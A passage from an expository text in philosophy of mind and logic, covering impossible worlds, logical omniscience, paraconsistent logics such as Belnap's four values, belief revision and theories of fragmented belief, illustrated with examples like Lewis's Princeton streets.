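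Neither could be true without the other, but a reader can imagine the first without giving relativity a thought.

Beall raises a difficulty about the word "actually". Suppose that "actually, B" is true at any world just when B is true in the actual world. We can characterise an object, Beetle, as self-identical and such that, actually, the moon is made of cheese. If Beetle meets this description at any world, then the moon really is made of cheese. Priest can avoid this conclusion by denying that "actually" ever works in this way. But much of the appeal of his account is that it accommodates every property we can think of, and this would be an exception. Beall does not claim that the difficulty is fatal.

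We can avoid it in any case if we only want an account of contents, because we can use impossible worlds without accepting non-existent objects. We need w5 to represent Mara's contradictory belief about rain, but we don't need an object like Beetle. Beall also points out that Priest gives no account of what aboutness is. Priest tells us how to evaluate the sentence "Mara believes that p", but not which facts about Mara give her belief its content.

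### The danger of allowing any world

If every list of sentences counts as a world, we avoid logical omniscience completely, but we lose the logical connections between beliefs. Bjerring points out in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* that any two sentences will then differ in content, because some list contains one and not the other. The content of a sentence is just the set of lists that include it, so we learn nothing from the content that we could not have learned from the sentence. Mara could believe that it is raining and Dr Shah is in without believing that it is raining. Perhaps someone could be in this state, but we normally assume that people are not.

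A natural compromise is to keep only the impossible worlds that a sensible person might not recognise as impossible. David Lewis wrote to Priest that he could reason about "subtly" impossible situations and rejected suppositions that led to "blatant" impossibilities, but did not understand the distinction. Bjerring tries to make it precise by calling a set of sentences blatantly inconsistent if we can derive a contradiction from it with at most one application of a basic logical rule, and subtly inconsistent if we need more.

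How obvious an inconsistency is has little to do with length. A very long conjunction that includes both "A" and "not-A" can be obviously inconsistent. The statement that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes is short, but neither it nor its negation is obviously false. The limit also doesn't have to be exactly one step, since Bjerring is willing to use any small number.

Bjerring's theorem is that this compromise fails if every world is complete, meaning that it includes each sentence or its negation. An example shows why. Suppose a world includes these four sentences:

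1. If it is Friday, then if it is raining, Mara drives.
2. It is Friday.
3. It is raining.
4. Mara does not drive.

The four sentences cannot all be true, but it takes two steps to show this. From 1 and 2 we get "if it is raining, Mara drives", and from that and 3 we get "Mara drives", which contradicts 4. So on their own they are only subtly inconsistent. But a complete world must also include either "if it is raining, Mara drives" or its negation, and either one makes the world blatantly impossible. The conditional and 3 give "Mara drives" in a single step, which contradicts 4, while the negation contradicts 1 and 2 in a single step.

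The same thing happens with a longer proof. A complete world has to accept or reject every line of it, so if it accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion, it must go wrong at some particular step. Bjerring proves the general result for propositional logic, the logic of words like "not", "and" and "if". The proof treats "if A then B" as false only when A is true and B is false, and defines the other connectives from "not" and "if":

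1. A complete world is possible if it meets two conditions. It never includes both A and not-A, and it includes "if A then B" exactly when it lacks A or includes B.
2. So an impossible complete world must break one of these conditions.
3. If it breaks the first, it includes a contradiction already.
4. If it breaks the second by including "if A then B", it also includes A and not-B. One step takes us from A and "if A then B" to B, which contradicts not-B.
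5. If it breaks the second by including "not (if A then B)", it also includes either not-A or B. One step takes us from "not (if A then B)" to both A and not-B, and one of these contradicts what the world includes.
6. So every impossible complete world is blatantly impossible.

Removing the blatantly impossible worlds therefore leaves only possible ones and makes everyone logically omniscient again, while keeping them again allows people to fail to make even the simplest inferences. Bjerring expects similar results for stronger logics.

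### Jago's reply

The theorem does not apply to *partial* worlds, which leave some questions unsettled. A world that includes the four sentences about Mara but leaves "if it is raining, Mara drives" unsettled is still subtly impossible. Bjerring allows that partial worlds may solve the problem, but sees difficulties with them too. A world that includes only "A and B" contains no contradiction, but it is hard to see how a competent person could regard it as a way things might be, since she would expect it to include A. We therefore need some rule about how much a world may leave out.

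Mark Jago has defended a version of the compromise in several works since 2006. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the worlds that a rational but imperfect person's beliefs leave open include all the possibilities and those impossibilities that are not obvious. Someone may leave open a world where Fermat's Last Theorem is false, but nobody should leave open a world where 0 is 1. An impossibility is less obvious the more reasoning it takes to derive a contradiction from it.

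This raises a puzzle that would remain even without Bjerring's theorem. A long proof consists of easy steps. If a person believes the premises but not the conclusion, there must be some easy step where she believes what comes before it but not what comes after. It seems wrong to call her rational and also say that she misses something so simple. Jago (2014) answers that there is such a step, but no definite fact about which one it is. Likewise, if we remove grains from a heap of sand one at a time, eventually there is no heap, but we cannot point to a grain whose removal destroyed it. On Jago's view, we can say that a rational person misses some easy consequence of her beliefs, but we can never correctly give an example.

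This explains well why we hesitate to accuse a competent person of missing any particular easy step. But it would not answer Bjerring if Jago's worlds had to be complete, because every impossible world would be a single step from contradiction, and a single step is obvious wherever we set the boundary between obvious and unobvious steps. Jago can allow partial worlds because he takes impossible worlds to be representations, and most representations leave things out.

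A more serious weakness is the use of proof length to measure obviousness. As the encyclopedia notes, it isn't clear that longer proofs are less obvious. I can see at a glance that "A and B and C and D and E" implies A, though the derivation may take four steps, while a three-line proof may depend on an idea that nobody had for a century. The measure might also have to vary from person to person, since a logician will easily see some inconsistencies that a beginner would miss.

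Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, argue that a model should describe what people can infer as well as what they already believe. A student who has not yet worked out that Mara drives may still be a competent reasoner, because he would work it out if he took a moment to think. This seems to describe competence better than treating him as already believing everything he could easily work out. It also fits the finding that people answered the whale questions more consistently when they had just been asked about mammals.

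Other accounts rely even less on worlds. Bozdağ's *Belief Revision Based on Information States* (2025) starts from collections of information, which may be inconsistent, and treats changes in belief as resulting from changes in that information.

### Contents with parts

Another approach is to give up the idea that a content is a set of worlds. On this view, contents are *structured propositions*, which have parts in a certain arrangement, much as sentences do. The content of "it is raining and it is not raining" might be

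⟨AND, R, ⟨NOT, R⟩⟩,

where R is the content of "it is raining". We can put these parts together whether or not the result could be true, just as we can write the sentence. The corresponding content about Dr Shah has different parts, so the two contradictions differ. Scott Soames attacked the possible-worlds account of propositions in 1987 for failing to make such distinctions. Salmon's view of Pierre fits this approach, since for Salmon the content of a belief about London has London itself as a part.

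If believing is a relation to a structured proposition, a person can believe R and believe ⟨NOT, R⟩ without believing their conjunction, because holding one belief doesn't automatically involve holding another. This avoids logical omniscience, but we need a separate theory of reasoning to explain why someone who believes a conjunction almost always believes both halves.

Structured propositions can also be too fine-grained. "It is raining and Dr Shah is in" and "Dr Shah is in and it is raining" have the same parts in a different order. If the order matters, two people who each say one of these sentences believe different things, although they would surely say that they agreed. The same may be true of "Mara is taller than Jay" and "Jay is shorter than Mara". We could ignore some differences of structure, but then we have to say which, and a difference that is trivial for describing agreement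 may matter for describing a proof. It is also unclear what parts the content of an experience would have. The viewer of the tri-bar sees three joined bars, but not in the order of any sentence.

Impossible worlds have the same problem if we accept all of Priest's open worlds, since some open world includes one of the sentences about rain and Dr Shah but not the other. Their advantage is that we can choose which worlds to accept. If we want "p and q" to have the same content as "q and p", we can leave out every world where only one of the two is true. David Ripley argued in 2012 that using worlds in this way is a better solution than structured propositions.

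Whether structured propositions are fine-grained enough depends on what their parts are. If the planet itself is a part, then "Hesperus is a planet" and "Phosphorus is a planet" have the same parts in the same order, and we need something like Salmon's guises to explain how anyone could accept one and reject the other. If the parts are ways of thinking of the planet, the contents differ. Franz Berto and Jago, in *Impossible Worlds*, find senses obscure because they are supposed to be neither physical nor mental. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Impossible Worlds* replies that we can identify senses with concepts. Psychologists already use concepts to explain how people sort things into kinds and how children's thinking develops, so we have good evidence that concepts exist, though much about their nature is unknown. Identifying senses with concepts makes them less mysterious,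 but it doesn't tell us when two people have the same concept, which was also the difficulty with Pierre's mental files.

### Which account to use

| Account | Can contradictory contents differ? | What does the believer count as believing? | What constrains the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds only | No | Everything that follows from their beliefs; if these conflict, everything | Classical logic |
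| All impossible worlds, including open ones | Yes, whenever the sentences differ | Whatever is true at all the worlds left open, even if obvious consequences are missing | Almost nothing, unless we add limits |
| Partial worlds without obvious contradictions | Yes, if the contradictions are subtle | Most easy consequences of their beliefs, with gaps that we cannot locate | A measure of obviousness |
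| Structured propositions | Yes, if the parts or their order differ | Only the propositions they stand in the belief relation to | A theory of the parts, and a separate theory of reasoning |

Possible worlds are still the simplest choice for a believer whose beliefs are consistent and whose reasoning we can take for granted. If we need to know which line of a proof someone has failed to accept, structured propositions are more convenient because they represent each line separately.

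The third row has a drawback. If we remove every blatantly impossible world from the model, the content of "it is raining and it is not raining" is the empty set again. We then can't describe anyone who believes it, or say how her belief differs from a belief in another plain contradiction. The rock may have the same problem, since it takes little reasoning to see that nothing can rise for ten seconds and get no higher. It is better to keep the blatantly impossible worlds for describing contents, and to treat Jago's restriction as a claim about which worlds a rational person's beliefs leave open. Bjerring mentions this arrangement as an alternative and notes that the theorem applies to it equally, so the subtly impossible worlds must still be partial. But it lets us describe Mara with w5 and then ask whether anyone as sensible as Mara could be like that.

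## Limiting what follows from contradictory beliefs

We can use an impossible world to describe someone who believes that it is both raining and not raining, but we decide what else is true at that world, so we still need rules for what follows from inconsistent beliefs. Logicians often approach this problem by imagining a database that collects reports from several people. Suppose that in an office's database, the caretaker enters that it is raining (p), a visitor enters that it is not raining (not-p), and the receptionist enters that Dr Shah is in (q). Nobody has entered anything about whether the building is on fire (r).

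### How a contradiction implies everything

In classical logic, these reports imply that the building is on fire:

1. p. (This is the caretaker's report.)
2. not-p. (This is the visitor's report.)
3. p or r. (This follows from 1 by *addition*: if a statement is true, then either it or any other statement you like is true.)
4. r. (This follows from 2 and 3 by *disjunctive syllogism*: if at least one of two statements is true, and the first is not, then the second is.)

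The same steps would show that the building is not on fire, or that whales are fish. If we start from the single statement "p and not-p", we also need *simplification*, the rule that a conjunction implies each of its halves.

Explosion is a fairly recent addition to logic. *Paraconsistency and its Possibilities* (Priest, 2026) traces it to twelfth-century Paris, where William of Soissons probably introduced it. It became standard only with the mathematical logic of Frege and Russell. Logicians call a logic *paraconsistent* if explosion is not valid in it.

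To block the argument, we have to reject one of the rules or stop people from using them together. Hardly anyone wants to give up simplification. Addition looks harmless too, though one might object that it introduces an unrelated topic, such as fires in an argument about the weather. Most of the proposals below restrict either disjunctive syllogism or which reports we may combine.

In 1959 Timothy Smiley proposed keeping the steps but not letting us chain them. Roughly, he accepted a classical inference only if its premises are consistent with each other and its conclusion is not a logical truth, or if it has the same form as an inference that meets those conditions. On this test, "p" and "not-p" imply "not-p and (p or r)", because the same form of argument works for any two unrelated statements. That conclusion is consistent and implies r, but "p" and "not-p" do not imply r. This is a strange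 way to reason, because someone who had reached the middle statement would need to remember how she got there to know whether she could infer r. Priest thinks any logic meant as an account of good reasoning should let us chain inferences.

We need to block explosion somewhere if we want to describe people. Otherwise, as in the possible-worlds account, Mara would believe everything as soon as she believed both the caretaker and the visitor, and we would have to predict that she would run out of the building. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) gives an example from science, Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. In this theory, an electron orbits the nucleus without radiating energy, but the theory also included Maxwell's equations, which imply that an orbiting electron must radiate. Physicists drew many conclusions from Bohr's theory, but they did not infer every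 possible claim about electrons from it.

None of this requires *dialetheism*, the view that some contradictions are true, and most paraconsistent logics do not depend on it. Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators*, says that nothing could be literally both true and false, and declines to argue the point. But he accepts that a sentence and its negation can both be true *according to* someone's beliefs or a database. In the office, either the caretaker or the visitor is wrong, and we only want to know what to conclude from their reports.

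### Dividing the reports into consistent sets

Rescher and Manor (1970) propose in *On inference from inconsistent premisses* that we draw conclusions from the *maximal consistent subsets* of what we have been told. A subset of the reports is maximal consistent if it is consistent and adding any of the remaining reports would make it inconsistent. Suppose the reports are p, not-p and q. The set {p} is consistent but not maximal, because we could add q. The set {p, not-p} is not consistent. The maximal consistent subsets are {p, q} and {not-p, q}.

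We can then ask what follows from at least one of these sets, or what follows from all of them.

| Statement | Follows from {p, q}? | Follows from {not-p, q}? | From at least one? | From all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| not-p | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| q | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| p and q | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| p and not-p | No | No | No | No |
| p or r | Yes | No | Yes | No |
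| r | No | No | No | No |

Neither reading lets us conclude that the building is on fire. If we accept whatever follows from at least one set, we get both p and not-p but not "p and not-p", so adjunction fails. Disjunctive syllogism fails for the same reason: "p or r" comes from one set and "not-p" from the other, and no set contains both. Rescher and Manor think this reading allows too many conclusions, since they can contradict each other, and that requiring a conclusion to follow from every set allows too few. They suggest using some preference to choose among the sets and accepting whatever follows from all the preferred ones.

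The stricter reading usually describes Mara wrongly. If when she thinks of the caretaker she says that it is raining, and when she thinks of the visitor she says that it is not, saying that she believes only that Dr Shah is in does not help us understand her. The stricter reading better suits someone who has to use the database and wants to rely only on what nobody disputes.

The more generous reading fits multi-state inconsistency quite well, because Mara can have both beliefs about the rain without believing that it is raining and not raining. But it still attributes too many beliefs to people. For example, someone who told Sommer and Lombrozo that whales are mammals, that all mammals have hair, and that whales don't have hair would also count as already believing that whales do have hair, because that follows from her first two answers, which are consistent with each other. It would be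 more accurate to say only that she could work out that whales have hair.

The results also depend on how we count beliefs. Suppose the caretaker had made one report, "it is raining and Dr Shah is in", and the receptionist had said nothing. The maximal consistent subsets would then be {p and q} and {not-p}, and q would no longer follow from both. We can look up who entered what in a database, but it is much harder to say whether Mara has one belief about the rain and Dr Shah or two.

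### Jaśkowski's discussion

The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski had already given up adjunction in 1948, when he published a logic of discussion. People in a discussion can contradict each other even when each is consistent. We can represent what each person says by a possible world, and count a statement as holding in the discussion if it is true at at least one of these worlds. In the office, p holds because of the caretaker and not-p holds because of the visitor, but "p and not-p" does not hold, because it is true at no possible world.

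Jaśkowski's logic is stricter than Rescher and Manor's about combining reports. If the caretaker says that it is raining and the receptionist says that Dr Shah is in, it does not follow that anyone thinks both, so we cannot infer "it is raining and Dr Shah is in". Ordinary conditionals raise a similar problem. If one person says that it is raining, and another says that if it is raining the match is off, perhaps nobody thinks the match is off. Jaśkowski therefore introduced a special conditional, which means roughly "if someone here says that A, then B". He also defined a special "and", which lets us report that it is raining and that somebody says it is not, and so record a disagreement without attributing a contradiction to anyone.

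Batens (2003) notes in *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations* that Rescher and Manor's methods can also be applied to discussions of this kind. If the visitor had entered "p and not-p" as a single sentence, no possible world could represent his contribution, and in Jaśkowski's logic everything would follow from it. Rescher and Manor would instead leave his report out, because it belongs to no consistent subset. So neither approach describes single-state inconsistency well.

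Treating a believer as several participants in a discussion, each consistent, works better for people who keep two bodies of opinion apart. *Towards the consistency of an inconsistent mind* (Grygiel, 2010) argues that the mind follows a faulty algorithm equivalent to a contradictory formal system. One of its examples is the medieval theory of double truth, on which a claim could be true in philosophy and false in theology. But someone who held this theory could be treated as two consistent participants, a philosopher and a theologian. The example does not show that any single piece of his reasoning used contradictory premises.

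Ray Jennings and Peter Schotch developed a more cautious method for cases where we do not know which beliefs go together. They find the smallest number of consistent groups into which the reports can be divided. In the office example, that number is two. A conclusion follows if, however we divide the reports into that many consistent groups, at least one group implies it. So p, not-p and q each follow, but "p and q" does not, because the groups could be {p} and {not-p, q}. These seem the right conclusions to draw if we know that Mara has inconsistent beliefs about the rain, but not which of them she has in mind when she thinks of Dr Shah.

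Sometimes people reason successfully by carrying a result from one group to another. Early users of the calculus found the slope of the curve *x*² by taking a very small change *h* in *x*:

((*x* + *h*)² − *x*²) / *h* = 2*x* + *h*.

To find the derivative of *x*², early users of the calculus divided by a small increment *h*, which they could do only if *h* was not zero. They then dropped the remaining *h*, as if it were zero, to get the right answer, 2*x*. Bryson Brown and Priest describe this kind of reasoning with a method called "chunk and permeate". One chunk contains the assumption that *h* is not zero, and the other contains the assumption that it is. Only the result of the division passes from the first chunk to the second, so the two assumptions are never used together. The method shows how an inconsistent theory could be useful, but we have to know what the mathematicians were willing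 to carry from one chunk to the other, and we cannot learn that from logic alone.

### Belnap's four values

Another approach is to keep all the reports together and change the rules for "not", "and" and "or". The American logician Nuel Belnap recommended this in the 1970s for a computer that answers questions from stored information, in a paper reprinted as Belnap (2019), *How a Computer Should Think*. A statement can have one of four values. People may have told the computer only that it is true, only that it is false, both, or neither. The values of longer statements depend on those of their parts:

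- "Not-A" is told true if A is told false, and told false if A is told true.
- "A and B" is told true if both parts are told true, and told false if at least one part is told false.
- "A or B" is told true if at least one part is told true, and told false if both parts are told false.

These are the usual rules, except that we work out truth and falsity separately, because a statement that is told true may also be told false. In the office they give the following results.

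| Statement | Told true? | Told false? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Yes | Yes | Both |
| not-p | Yes | Yes | Both |
| q | Yes | No | True only |
| r | No | No | Neither |
| p and not-p | Yes | Yes | Both |
| p or r | Yes | No | True only |
| r or not-r | No | No | Neither |

An inference is valid if its conclusion is told true whenever all its premises are. "p or r" and "not-p" are both told true, but r is not, so disjunctive syllogism is invalid and line 4 of the argument for explosion fails. Adjunction, addition and simplification remain valid.

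In an essay in Omori and Wansing's *New Essays on Belnap-Dunn Logic* (2019), J. Michael Dunn, who worked out the rules for this logic, recalls how he used to teach the argument. He would tell his class that one of p and r must be true, and that "not-p" says that p isn't the true one. Once a student shouted, "But p was the true one". Dunn decided the student was right. The only reason to accept "p or r" was the caretaker's report of rain, and the visitor's report conflicts with that reason without providing another. Dunn adds that he is not claiming any sentence really is both true and false.

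If we give up disjunctive syllogism and read "if p then r" as "not-p or r", we can no longer infer r from "p" and "if p then r", as *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* (2022) points out. We also lose disjunctive syllogism for subjects on which nobody disagrees. Suppose someone enters "Dr Shah is away or the lab is open", and the receptionist has said that Dr Shah is in. We would like to conclude that the lab is open, but this inference is a disjunctive syllogism, so it is no longer valid.

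We could make disjunctive syllogism valid again by accepting only statements that are told true and not told false. But the resulting logic is not paraconsistent, as an interviewer quoted in *The Value of the One Value* observes. "p" and "not-p" can never both have the value "true only", so there is no case in which both premises have it and an arbitrary conclusion r does not.

Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered, are a better solution. We assume that each statement is consistent until we find otherwise. We can conclude that the lab is open, because nothing yet conflicts with the report that Dr Shah is in. If someone later reports that she is away, we withdraw the conclusion. We may also have to withdraw it if further reasoning reveals a conflict among the reports we already have. This is closer to how people behave, since someone who hears conflicting weather reports still draws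 ordinary conclusions about Dr Shah.

### Whether the four values describe a mind

Belnap said how a computer *should* sometimes reason, and according to Lewis he declined to suggest that people might deal with inconsistency in the same way. There are good reasons for his caution. The caretaker and the visitor can both tell Mara about the weather without her believing either of them. To use the four values for her beliefs, we have to replace "told true" with "believed", and then the rule for "and" implies that if Mara believes p and also believes not-p, she believes "p and not-p". We would again lose the distinction between single-state and multi-state inconsistency.

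Lewis makes a similar objection. He thinks a person's beliefs may be divided into parts that are never all active together. A conjunction may then belong to none of the parts even though each half belongs to one. If so, Belnap's rule for "and" does not apply. But if Mara does have the single belief that it is both raining and not raining, Belnap's four values describe her better than maximal consistent subsets do, because they let us attribute that belief to her without also attributing the belief that the building is on fire.

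The rule for "and" can also give odd results for databases. Ciucci and Dubois (2019), in *A capacity-based framework encompassing Belnap–Dunn logic for reasoning about multisource information*, classify statements by what each source says or implies. A statement is supported if some source implies it and none implies its negation, rejected if the reverse holds, conflicting if there are sources on both sides, and unknown if there are none. If one source implies p and another implies not-p, then p is conflicting, but "p and not-p" is rejected, because no consistent source implies it and every source that reasons classically implies its negation. Belnap gives the value "both" to p and also to "p and not-p", because he calculates a conjunction's value from the values of its parts without checking whether any one source said it.

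Ciucci and Dubois also point out that Belnap's sources report only on simple statements. Suppose the receptionist knows that either Mara or Jay took the key, but not which. She hasn't told the computer that Mara took it or that Jay did, so both statements have the value "neither". By Belnap's rule, "Mara or Jay took it" also has the value "neither", so the computer doesn't record what she knows.

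Didier Dubois had objected more generally, in *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values*, that the logic confuses truth-values with states of information. Compare "r or not-r" with "r or s", where s is another statement that nobody has mentioned. The parts of each have the value "neither", so any table must give both statements the same value. But we should surely accept that the building is either on fire or not on fire, whatever anyone has told us, and we should not accept "r or s" without evidence. Heinrich Wansing and Belnap replied, and Omori and Wansing describe the dispute as being about whether the values are epistemic or informational. If the values only record what people have told a computer, "r or not-r" can reasonably have the value "neither", because nobody has told the computer that. If they represent what a person believes or ought to believe, Dubois's objection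 seems right.

### Giving up a belief

We could also remove the contradiction instead of tolerating it. Theories of *belief revision* give rules for changing a set of beliefs when new information arrives. The standard theory is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Suppose the database contains only p and q, and we then decide to accept the visitor's report. We first give up enough to stop p from following, which leaves q. Then we add not-p, which gives {not-p, q}. We keep q because we should give up no more than we have to.

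This was easy because we had already decided to believe the visitor. If we start with all three reports and no view about who is right, we can restore consistency by dropping either p or not-p, which gives the two maximal consistent subsets again. Logic alone does not settle which to drop. There can also be more than two options. Someone who notices the conflict in her beliefs about whales could give up any one of three beliefs, and someone who had inferred from a wet coat that it was raining could decide that the coat was dry or that coats get wet in other ways.

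To choose, we need to know something besides the contents of the reports, such as which source is more reliable. Benferhat, Cayrol and colleagues, in *Inconsistency management and prioritized syntax-based entailment*, treat such an ordering as basic both to revising beliefs and to drawing conclusions from inconsistent ones. If the caretaker has been outside and the visitor is guessing, we should rank p above not-p and keep {p, q}. But sometimes we know nothing about the sources, or think they are equally good. Roos (2024), in *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge*, handles such ties by considering each premise that could be removed. If we then accept only what follows whichever premise we remove, we are left with q and its consequences, as we were when we required a conclusion to follow from all of Rescher and Manor's sets.

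Ciucci and Dubois call merging reports into a single consistent set "destructive" because it throws information away. If we delete the visitor's report and later learn that the caretaker invented his, we will have no report left to rely on. It is safer to keep both reports and choose between them only when we need an answer.

Belief revision describes some people well. Sommer and Lombrozo's inconsistent participants almost always moved towards consistency when they changed their answers. What someone gives up is also evidence of which beliefs she holds more firmly. But people must notice a conflict before they can remove it, and no general procedure can detect every contradiction. Even when people notice a conflict, they may have seemingly overwhelming evidence on both sides, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that remaining inconsistent can then be rational.

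The standard theory also cannot describe such people before they revise their beliefs. AGM uses classical logic, so any set of beliefs that contains p and not-p entails every proposition. To work out what Mara should give up, we first have to say what she believes while she still believes both the caretaker and the visitor, which requires one of the methods that leave the contradiction in place.

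## Dividing one believer's beliefs into separate sets

People whose beliefs are inconsistent usually get through the day without trouble. Lewis thought they manage this because they never use all their beliefs at once, and in *Logic for Equivocators* he offered himself as an example. He used to believe three things about Princeton, where he taught:

1. Nassau Street runs roughly east–west.
2. The railway near it runs roughly north–south.
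3. The street and the railway are roughly parallel.

Lewis believed that a street ran roughly east–west, that a railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel, where "roughly" meant to within 20 degrees. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three, because if the first two are true, the street and the railway are at least 50 degrees apart. Lewis says that he believed each of the three but never their conjunction. His beliefs formed overlapping *fragments*, each consistent, and he acted on different fragments in different situations.

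### Two maps of Princeton

Lewis did not describe how he acted on these beliefs. Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, supplies some behaviour that each belief would explain.

| What Lewis does | The belief that explains it |
|---|---|
| On Nassau Street, when someone asks which way is north, he points at right angles to the street | The street runs east–west |
| On the train, when someone asks the same question, he points along the track | The railway runs north–south |
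| To get from either one to the other, he sets off at right angles to it | The street and the railway are parallel |

The philosopher Frank Ramsey described belief as a map by which we steer. No possible layout of Princeton fits all three beliefs, so no single consistent map can explain everything Lewis does. He acts on one possible layout when he is on the street and a different one when he is on the train. Egan argues that giving him an inconsistent map, by adding impossible worlds, hardly helps, because Lewis does not behave like a man who thinks the town is geometrically impossible. It is hard to say how such a man would behave, but he might choose directions at random or start reading about unusual geometries.

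Egan therefore follows Seth Yalcin in comparing belief to an atlas. Lewis's atlas has two maps.

| Where he uses the map | Nassau Street runs | The railway runs |
|---|---|---|
| On Nassau Street | East–west | East–west |
| On the train | North–south | North–south |

The street and the railway are parallel on both maps, so that belief guided Lewis everywhere. We can model each map as a set of possible worlds, with no impossible ones. Lewis's rule is that a person believes whatever is true according to at least one fragment. He therefore believed all three claims, but not their conjunction, which is true on neither map. On this view, an inference from a single premise never mixes fragments, but an inference from several premises may, and then the person may not believe its conclusion. When Lewis put his beliefs together, he concluded that the street and the railway both run northeast–southwest.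 He gave up his earlier beliefs about their compass directions and kept the belief that they are parallel, which had been on both maps.

Rescher and Manor's method would divide Lewis's beliefs into three sets rather than two, because each pair of his beliefs is a maximal consistent subset. In the third set, the street runs east–west, the railway runs north–south, and the two are not parallel. Lewis had no such fragment, but someone else might. Norby's *Against fragmentation* describes a man called Magellan, who has three similar beliefs about the streets of his town. Magellan sometimes relies on both compass directions together, and at other times on the belief that the streets are parallel. We therefore cannot work out a person's fragments from the contents of their beliefs without also looking at what they do.

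### Knowing something for one purpose only

A person's beliefs can be divided even if they do not conflict. Egan's example is Lucille, who knows the film *The Sound of Music*. If someone asks her to name the youngest von Trapp child, she hesitates and says she doesn't know. If they ask whether the name was Gretl, she says that of course it was. Both questions ask for the same information. We can't explain her first answer if she was confident all along that the name was Gretl, or her certainty in the second if she wasn't.

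Lucille might agree to any name, which we could check by suggesting wrong ones. If she firmly rejects them and accepts only Gretl, she must have had the information before anyone mentioned it.

Egan also describes a friend who was watching a film on television when a storm cut off the power to the house. The friend went upstairs to check email instead, on a computer that needed the same power. Someone who makes this mistake may slap their forehead when the computer fails to start, which suggests that they already knew it would not work. On Egan's account, the friend updated the beliefs that were guiding them about the television, but not the ones about the computer. If people always updated every fragment with new information, the fragments would become more and more alike, and it would be hard to explain how beliefs became divided in the first place.

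### Elga and Rayo's tables

A reverse telephone book contains the same information as an ordinary one but lists it by number, so only the reverse book is much help to someone who has a number and wants a name. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, think human memory is often like this. In their example, Jack can say where Beatrice Ogden lives when he hears her name, but he cannot give her name when he hears her apartment number. They describe such people with an *access table*, which lists situations and the information the person can use in each. We can predict what the person will do from this table and their desires.

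The tables are most useful for people whose information conflicts. Suppose a witness to a crime confidently picks bearded men out of line-ups, but confidently describes a man without a beard when she helps a police artist draw the criminal. A second witness does the reverse.

| Task | What the first witness relies on | What the second witness relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a man from a line-up | He had a beard | He had no beard |
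| Helping to draw him | He had no beard | He had a beard |

If we say only that each witness believes both that the criminal had a beard and that he did not, we describe the witnesses identically, although they will do opposite things. It would be wrong to call them unsure, since neither hesitates.

The situations in a table have to include kinds of behaviour as well as times and places. Egan, adapting an example of Robert Stalnaker's, describes a chess player who plays expertly while giving sincere but terrible advice to people at the other boards. Elga and Rayo point out that cyclists usually begin a right turn by steering left. Competent cyclists do this easily, but most would say the opposite if asked to explain how to turn.

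For Elga and Rayo, a fragment is just a row of the table. They do not claim that anything in the brain corresponds to it, and two creatures with quite different brains could have the same table. They also reject Lewis's rule that a person believes whatever is in any one of their fragments. They would attribute a belief to someone only if the table predicts enough of the behaviour we ordinarily expect from a person with that belief. The first witness has two contradictory beliefs about the beard under Lewis's rule, but she may have neither under Elga and Rayo's, because she does only part of what we would expect from someone with either belief. The police need not choose between these rules, because they need to know only what she will do in each task.

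### Beliefs as answers to questions

Yalcin and others have proposed that people have beliefs only relative to questions. They treat a question as a way of dividing the possible worlds into groups. With the four worlds we used earlier, "Is it raining?" divides them into {w1, w2} and {w3, w4}, while "Is Dr Shah in?" divides them into {w1, w3} and {w2, w4}. An answer selects one or more of the groups. Someone whose beliefs do not divide the worlds finely enough may miss a consequence of what they believe.

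In *Questions in Action*, Hoek (2022) defines the content of a belief as a question paired with an answer. Two beliefs can then be true in exactly the same worlds and still differ. In one of his examples, Juliet finds a smudged telephone message and recognises the last four digits, 6300, as Romeo's. Later, in a phone booth, she cannot remember how his number ends. She has an answer to "Whose number ends in 6300?" but not to "What are the last four digits of Romeo's number?"

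We can often tell which question someone's choice raises. Suppose a guest is choosing a wine for dinner, and the best choice depends on whether the host serves chicken, beef or herring. Knowing which it is would settle the value of every option, so the choice raises the question "What's for dinner?". Hoek thinks that people act on their beliefs whenever they face the questions those beliefs answer. He objects that Elga and Rayo's conditions have no such connection with what a person believes. If Mary eats beans every day because she thinks this will keep her healthy, her belief seems to explain what she does. But if people acted on their beliefs only in separately listed situations, we would expect Mary to eat beans only in some of them.

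Hoek calls the resulting belief states "non-fragmented and holistic", so classing his theory as a kind of fragmentation would be misleading. In his theory, a person's answers belong to one loosely connected web, but the person need not believe everything that follows from them, and some of the answers may be inconsistent. Lewis, for instance, could have had answers about the direction of the street, the direction of the railway and whether the two were parallel, without having asked himself how these answers fitted together.

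This works well for Juliet and Lucille, but less well for the witnesses. In both tasks, each witness seems to be answering the question of what the criminal looked like. Hoek could say that a witness also faces the question of which of these men did it when she views a line-up, but not when she helps with a sketch. But he would have to separate the questions finely enough to fit the witness's behaviour, so it is not clear that they explain it any better than a table does.

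### Separate memory stores

In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) claim that human memory stores information in separate structures. They set out five theses to contrast this view with a rival they call the Web.

| Subject | The Web | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | *Unity*: beliefs are in a single database | *Isolation*: information is in separate structures, each accessible without the others |
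| Conflict | *Consistency*: when one belief changes, all the others adjust to fit it | *Inconsistency*: a conflict within one fragment leads to revision, but a conflict between fragments need not |
| Revision | *Quineanism*: revision depends on the whole set of beliefs | *Locality*: people normally revise one fragment at a time |
| Copies | *Uniqueness*: there is only one copy of each belief | *Redundancy*: copies of a belief may be in several fragments |
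| Resistance | *Conservatism*: a belief is harder to give up if doing so would require more changes elsewhere | *Multiple Resistance*: the beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to give up |

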